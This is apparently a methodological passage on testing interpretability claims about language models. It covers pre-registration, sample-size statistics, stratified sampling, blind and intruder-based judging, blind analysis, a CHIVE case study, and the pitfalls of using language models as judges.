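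A researcher can't test a claim on the sentences that suggested it, so the researcher leaves them out. Particle physicists have a similar rule. According to *Reproducibility and Replication of Experimental Particle Physics Results* (2020), a team that uses early data to design an analysis must omit those data from the final result to call the analysis fully blind.

Posting a dated copy of the plan lets readers check that it was written before the results. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) calls this practice, known as pre-registration, "virtually non-existent" in AI safety evaluation. *What You Can't See Is Still What You Learn* (2026), a pre-registered study from another area of AI research, shows how to report a mistake. The researchers deposited their protocol and decision rules before generating any random seeds. They planned to evaluate nothing until all sixty training runs had finished,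 but their software evaluated each run as it ended. They disclose this and say that the intended protection against early results failed.

### How many examples?

A program can draw the sample using a random seed, a number that lets anyone repeat the same draw. The written plan should include the seed, because a researcher who tries several can keep the sample that best supports the claim. If half of all high scorers fit the claim, a sample of 20 has a 5.8 per cent chance of containing 14 or more that fit. The chance that at least one of ten such samples does is 45 per cent.

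If 14 of 20 examples fit, the estimate is 70 per cent, but the true rate could be quite different. The Wilson interval gives a plausible range for small samples:

[p̂ + z²/2n ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

Here p̂ is the share that fit, n is the number of examples, and z is 1.96 for a 95 per cent interval. For 14 of 20, the interval runs from 48 to 85 per cent, so the researcher can't quite rule out that only half of the high scorers fit.

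A sample with no counterexamples can also come from a population that has some. If counterexamples make up a share r of the population, the chance of seeing none in n examples is (1 − r)ⁿ. That chance is 5 per cent when r = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or about 3/n. If 30 examples include no counterexamples, the true rate could still be 9.5 per cent.

| Examples judged | 95% interval if 70% fit | Highest plausible rate of counterexamples if none appear |
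|---|---|---|
| 20 | 48% to 85% | 14% |
| 50 | 56% to 81% | 6% |
| 100 | 60% to 78% | 3% |
| 400 | 65% to 74% | 0.7% |

Twenty examples can be enough to tell a pattern that nearly always holds from one that rarely does, but telling a pattern that holds 60 per cent of the time from one that holds 70 per cent takes hundreds. These figures assume that the examples are independent, so it's best to take only one from each document.

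### Why sample low scores?

High scorers can show only how often a high score fits the claim. To find sentences that fit the claim but score low, the researcher has to read low scorers too. Stratified sampling does this by dividing the population into bands and drawing from each. Suppose the researcher judges 20 occurrences of "completely" from each of three score bands:

| Score band | Occurrences | Judged | Fit the claim | Estimated total that fit |
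|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest tenth | 100 | 20 | 14 | 70 |
| Next three-tenths | 300 | 20 | 6 | 90 |
| Lowest six-tenths | 600 | 20 | 5 | 150 |

About 310 occurrences of "completely" dismiss a health risk, but only 70 of them, or 23 per cent, are in the top tenth by score. Most of the high-scoring uses may dismiss a risk, so someone who read only those could easily conclude, wrongly, that "completely" usually scores high when it dismisses one. The estimate of 150 is rough, since 5 of 20 is consistent with anything from 67 to 281 occurrences.

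Each judged high scorer represents 5 occurrences and each judged low scorer represents 30, so the results need weighting. The weighted estimate is that 31 per cent of occurrences fit, whereas pooling the 60 examples without weights would give 42 per cent.

Researchers who explain individual neurons face the same problem. They often show people the inputs that activate a neuron most and ask whether an explanation describes them. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) shows that this measures only recall, the share of high-scoring inputs that the explanation covers. It does not measure precision, the share of inputs fitting the explanation that score high. In the example, recall is 70 per cent and precision is 23 per cent. The explanation "this input contains a word" would have perfect recall for almost any neuron.

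The way researchers set the bands also affects which examples readers see. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a forum post about a study of sparse autoencoders, points out that the study drew its examples from evenly spaced intervals of activation instead of from deciles, which each hold a tenth of the activations. If activations run from 0 to 10 and 95 per cent of them are below 1, the examples in nine of the ten equal intervals will all come from the top 5 per cent. The post suggests printing each interval's share of all activations beside its examples.

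A claim about a whole ranking also needs tokens from several frequency bands, such as 10 to 99 occurrences, 100 to 999, and 1,000 or more. *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), a study of a model that predicts protein structures, drew 50 latents from each of three frequency bands and tested each latent at several levels of activation. In an earlier comparison, the researchers had found no difference between stable and unstable latents, because all the latents came from a high-frequency range where almost none had a clear meaning.

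The researcher should then publish every judged example with its score, band and verdicts. Sixty short passages fit in an appendix.

### Blind judging, step by step

A judge who knows that a sentence scored high will tend to find reasons why it fits. Hiding the scores takes two people, as Bayesian Spectacles' *Flexible Yet Fair* explains for psychology experiments: one to prepare the data and another to analyse them. For the "completely" example, the procedure could be:

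1. The preparer removes scores, ranks, model names and anything else that reveals where a passage came from.
2. They add decoys, which are passages containing other tokens of similar frequency from the same corpus.
3. They shuffle everything and repeat a few passages to check whether the judges are consistent.
4. At least two judges, working alone, answer one written question about each passage: "Does this sentence dismiss a health risk?"
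5. The preparer reveals the scores only when all the votes are in.

Decoys show how easily a passage can fit the claim. If 14 of 20 high scorers fit and 12 of 20 decoys do too, the result mostly shows that dismissive advice is common in the corpus. If the judges see text shaded by attribution score, the decoys should also include passages shaded with shuffled scores.

Researchers should correct agreement between judges for chance. Suppose two judges each say "yes" to 40 of 50 passages and give the same answer on 36, or 72 per cent. Two people saying "yes" at random 80 per cent of the time would agree on 68 per cent on average. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, is therefore (0.72 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68), or 0.125, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. With a kappa this low, the question given to the judges is probably too vague, and the researcher should rewrite it and test it on fresh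 passages.

Some studies already work this way. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) showed images for 100 random features to four people and two AI models, without saying which method had produced them. *Reward misalignment as an opportunity for materials discovery* (2026) preregistered three blind evaluations, with 1,885 pairs in all. It also checked whether the judge's choices drifted over time, favoured one side of the screen or changed when a pair was repeated, and found none of these problems.

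Blinding can also fail if the material itself reveals what was hidden. *Does Your Trial Simulator Know What the Drug Does?* (2026) tested for this in medical data by asking a language model to guess a drug whose identity the researchers had withheld, then comparing how well the guesses matched the true drug and a randomly chosen one. A small team can ask someone to guess which passages are decoys and explain their guesses. Correct guesses don't always indicate a leak, since passages that fit the claim may really read differently, but the explanations should reveal any formatting that gives the decoys away.

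### Can people tell real heatmaps from shuffled ones?

A forced-choice test is useful when the evidence is a set of heatmaps. The preparer takes 20 random texts and makes two heatmaps of each, one with the real attribution scores and one with the same scores shuffled randomly among the text's tokens. A judge sees both in random order and picks the one that looks real.

Someone who guesses on all 20 questions will be right about 10 times. Of the 1,048,576 possible sequences of right and wrong answers, 21,700 contain at least 15 right answers, so the probability of doing that well by guessing is 0.021. A score of 14 isn't convincing, because the probability of guessing at least 14 right is 0.058.

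A test with 20 texts can easily miss a real ability. A judge who can pick the real heatmap 75 per cent of the time has only a 62 per cent chance of getting 15 or more right, the score needed for the probability of doing that well by guessing to fall below 0.05. With 40 texts, the score needed is 26, and the same judge would reach it about 95 per cent of the time. Two judges looking at the same 20 texts don't provide 40 independent trials, because a text that is easy for one tends to be easy for the other.

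People can often tell a real heatmap from a shuffled one even if the real one isn't faithful to the model. Shuffling often puts dark shading on commas and "the", so a judge can pick the real heatmap by choosing whichever version highlights longer words. Swapping scores only between words of similar length and frequency makes the test harder. Using heatmaps from an untrained network for comparison makes it harder still, and also tests whether the visible pattern depends on training.

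Success also does not show that readers will draw the right conclusion. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017) trained networks on images with captions and asked 50 people to judge from heatmaps whether the image or the caption mattered more to the network. They were right 52 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. They were also about as likely to feel very confident when wrong as when right.

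### Finding the intruder

Topic models sort the words of a corpus into themes and present each theme as a short list of top words, much like a token ranking. In *Reading Tea Leaves*, Chang, Boyd-Graber and colleagues (2009) tested whether such lists made sense to people. They took a topic's five most probable words, added an intruder, shuffled the six and asked people to pick out the intruder. In "dog, cat, horse, apple, pig, cow", nearly everyone picks "apple". If the words have no common theme, people can only guess, and about one in six will be right.

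The choice of intruder needs care. Chang and colleagues used words with low probability in the topic being tested but high probability in another, so that people couldn't spot the intruder just because it was rare. They also removed proper nouns, because early versions of the test required too much general knowledge. Eight people did each task.

Chang and colleagues compared three kinds of topic model on newspaper and encyclopedia articles. The kind that was usually best at predicting unseen text produced the topics that people found least coherent. They suggest the comparison may have been flawed because this kind of model learns links between topics, so some intruders may have come from closely related topics.

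Judges can agree almost perfectly and still be wrong about the model. In one case, a topic included "committee", "legislation", "proposal", "republican" and "taxis". Seven of the eight judges named "taxis" as the intruder, but it belonged to the topic and the intruder was another word.

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, adapted the test to the latents of a small language model. Judges saw four passages that activated a latent and one intruder that didn't, with some tokens highlighted in each. All four came from the same decile of activation, which the judges didn't know. On 56 latents, the judges found the intruder 65 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent by chance. In the highest deciles they averaged 78 per cent, so testing only top examples would have made the latents look clearer than they are. Paulo and Belrose did the judging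 themselves, so outsiders might do worse.

For a token ranking, the researcher can draw five words at random from the top 50, add an intruder of similar frequency from outside the top 50, and ask judges to pick it out. Capital letters and word fragments need tidying first because they could give the intruder away. If the judges succeed, that would show that the list has a theme, but not that the model relies on it. The latents that Heap and colleagues found in untrained networks would probably do well on this test, because many of them respond to a single token such as "old".

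### Hiding the answer from the analyst

Blind judging guards against bias in the verdicts on individual examples, but the researcher also decides which tokens to exclude, what minimum count to require and which words form a category. To avoid bias in such decisions, physicists hide the result from themselves while making them.

Roodman, in *Blind Analysis in Particle Physics*, describes how the KTeV experiment hid its result from its own physicists. Its software multiplied the result by either 1 or −1 and added a secret constant. The physicists could see that a change in method had moved the result, but not in which direction. They revealed the true value a week before announcing it. Roodman also gives a reason to be suspicious of unblinded work. A series of B meson lifetime measurements agreed so closely that chance would produce such agreement only 1.5 per cent of the time.

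A team comparing two models can similarly have a colleague label them X and Y at random, so that the analyst settles the word categories and cut-offs without knowing which choice would help the hypothesis. Masud and Parvez could have removed the doubt about their list of assurance words by writing it with the scores hidden.

Physicists disagree about whether blinding is worth the trouble. *Blind analysis in Physics experiments* (2023) argues that it can hinder the search for errors and hide unexpected events, and that the problem it is meant to solve may not exist. MacCoun and Perlmutter (2015), who want more fields to adopt blinding, argue that it can expose researchers to unexpected patterns, though they say future research should test how well it works. Because text is plentiful, researchers studying tokens can avoid much of this conflict by exploring one set of documents freely and keeping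 another for the blind test.

### CHIVE, an example from 2026

*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026), from Anthropic and its fellows programme, follows much of this advice. Its system, CHIVE, uses AI models to find and explain unexpected behaviour in a chatbot's replies, mostly to real users' prompts. It doesn't rank tokens, but it tests the same kind of claim, that some part of a text caused an output.

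In one case, the model Gemma gave the wrong range of results in 26 of 30 replies when describing a function called randomNum(max, min). CHIVE proposed that the names "max" and "min" caused the error. When CHIVE renamed them "a" and "b", only 1 of 30 replies had the error. Removing all the surrounding code made no real difference, which ruled out that code as the cause.

CHIVE samples 30 replies to each prompt, and Claude Opus 4.6 looks for odd behaviour in them. Before any experiment, Opus writes a yes-or-no question that defines the behaviour, and a different model applies this question to every reply. Opus then edits the prompt in 10 to 15 ways and measures how often the behaviour occurs with each version. A separate judge, also Opus, scores how well the experiments support the explanation, and only investigations that score at least 8 out of 10 go forward. Because the same model investigates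 and judges, the judge may overlook the investigator's mistakes.

Karvonen and colleagues label the four cases in one figure as hand-selected and link to 20 randomly selected investigations. If a reader found 17 of those 20 convincing, the confidence interval for the share of convincing investigations in the whole set would be 64 to 95 per cent. The researchers rely on the measured effects of the edits rather than the written explanations, many of which are probably incomplete or partly wrong. When a second AI agent redid the edits from short descriptions, it reproduced 1,433 of 1,637 results.

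They used these results to test three tools that describe a model's internal activity in words. An AI model, with or without one of these tools, read a conversation and predicted whether a given edit would change the behaviour. The model that described each edit wasn't shown the edit's effect, so the wording couldn't reveal the answer. The table shows AUROC scores, where 0.5 is chance.

| Information available | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
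|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| With activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| With natural-language autoencoder | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| With sparse autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

None of the tools helped, and two made Gemini clearly worse. Without the first row, the scores of about 0.81 would have looked like a success for the tools. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) recommends the same kind of baseline for human readers, comparing their predictions with and without an explanation.

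Quotations from such tools are weak evidence because a researcher can also find them for false hypotheses. In a further check, a judge that didn't know which hypotheses were true looked for supporting clues in the natural-language autoencoder's output. It found at least one for 47 per cent of the true hypotheses and 30 per cent of the false ones.

Filters reduced the test for Gemma from 4,433 claims to 1,294, mostly by removing behaviour with vague causes. Karvonen and colleagues report what each filter removed. They also repeated the test without the filters and got the same result. Others have begun to reuse the method. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) ran CHIVE on 4,000 more prompts and kept the separate scoring and the blind descriptions.

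### When a language model is the judge

AI judges are cheap enough to use on thousands of examples, and on some tasks they agree well with people. In Paulo and Belrose's intruder test, Claude Sonnet 3.5's scores for the latents correlated with people's scores at 0.85. A much smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, found the intruder only 27 per cent of the time, so each judge needs to be checked against people.

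Open-ended explanations are harder to judge. Karvonen and colleagues found that AI judges compare them unreliably, because explanations are often close to the true cause without being exactly right. Longer explanations can also score better just because they contain more guesses.

The reference answer may be doubtful. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) had an AI agent work out what parts of language models do, and used GPT-5 to match the agent's explanations to those in published papers. The agent seemed competitive with human experts. But one published explanation described an attention head as attending to the previous token, and the agent's experiments didn't consistently show this. In 150 examples from a general text collection, the previous token received the most attention only 42 per cent of the time. A judge that treated the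 published explanation as correct would have marked the agent wrong for reasonably questioning it.

Agents and judges can also rely on memorised findings instead of evidence. For one task, the agent's underlying model could reproduce the published findings without running any experiments, and the judge showed signs of having memorised them too. To test how much this mattered, Haklay and colleagues mixed randomly permuted data into the agent's experimental results. Accuracy fell sharply once more than 70 per cent of the mixture was permuted, so the agent wasn't relying on memory alone. With less permuted data, accuracy barely changed, either because the agent used memorised findings or because the pattern was still detectable.

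Researchers can test an AI judge of heatmaps in the same way, by giving it shuffled scores without telling it. If its ratings stay high, it is judging the text and not the attributions.

The scoring rule needs a baseline as well. *SAEBench* (2025) gives its judge a shuffled, unlabelled set of ten random passages and four chosen because they activate a latent, and asks which ones activate it. If none of the random passages activate the latent, a judge that always answers "no" will be right 71 per cent of the time.

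### Cost and rare behaviour

Two people each need an hour to judge 60 passages and 60 decoys at 30 seconds apiece. CHIVE costs about $1.90 per investigation, not counting the computing needed to run the chatbot. Of that, $0.75 pays for five readings by the judge, though Karvonen and colleagues think one reading would probably be enough.

The main weakness of a small random sample is that it often misses rare behaviour. If something happens in 1 per cent of replies, there is a 74 per cent chance that a sample of 30 won't include it. CHIVE studies only behaviour that occurs in at least 30 per cent of replies to a prompt, because lower rates are too noisy to measure with 30 replies. This threshold excludes many of the failures that matter most for safety.

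A targeted search can find cases of a behaviour, but it gives a poor estimate of how common they are. Suppose a keyword filter flags 500 of 100,000 transcripts, and 40 of 100 randomly chosen flagged ones show the behaviour. That suggests about 200 cases among the flagged transcripts. If the researcher reads 300 random unflagged transcripts and finds none, the rate there could still be as high as 1 per cent, which would add nearly 1,000 cases. The total could therefore be anywhere from about 200 to 1,200.

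A paper can still include a hand-picked example if the caption says how the researcher chose it. For "completely", the caption might read, "This is the clearest of the 14 high-scoring examples that fit, out of 20 drawn at random. All 60 judged examples are in the appendix." For a rare case, it might read, "We found this example by a keyword search of 100,000 transcripts. We don't know how common the behaviour is." If the researcher wrote prompts to provoke the behaviour, the caption should also say how many prompts they tried.
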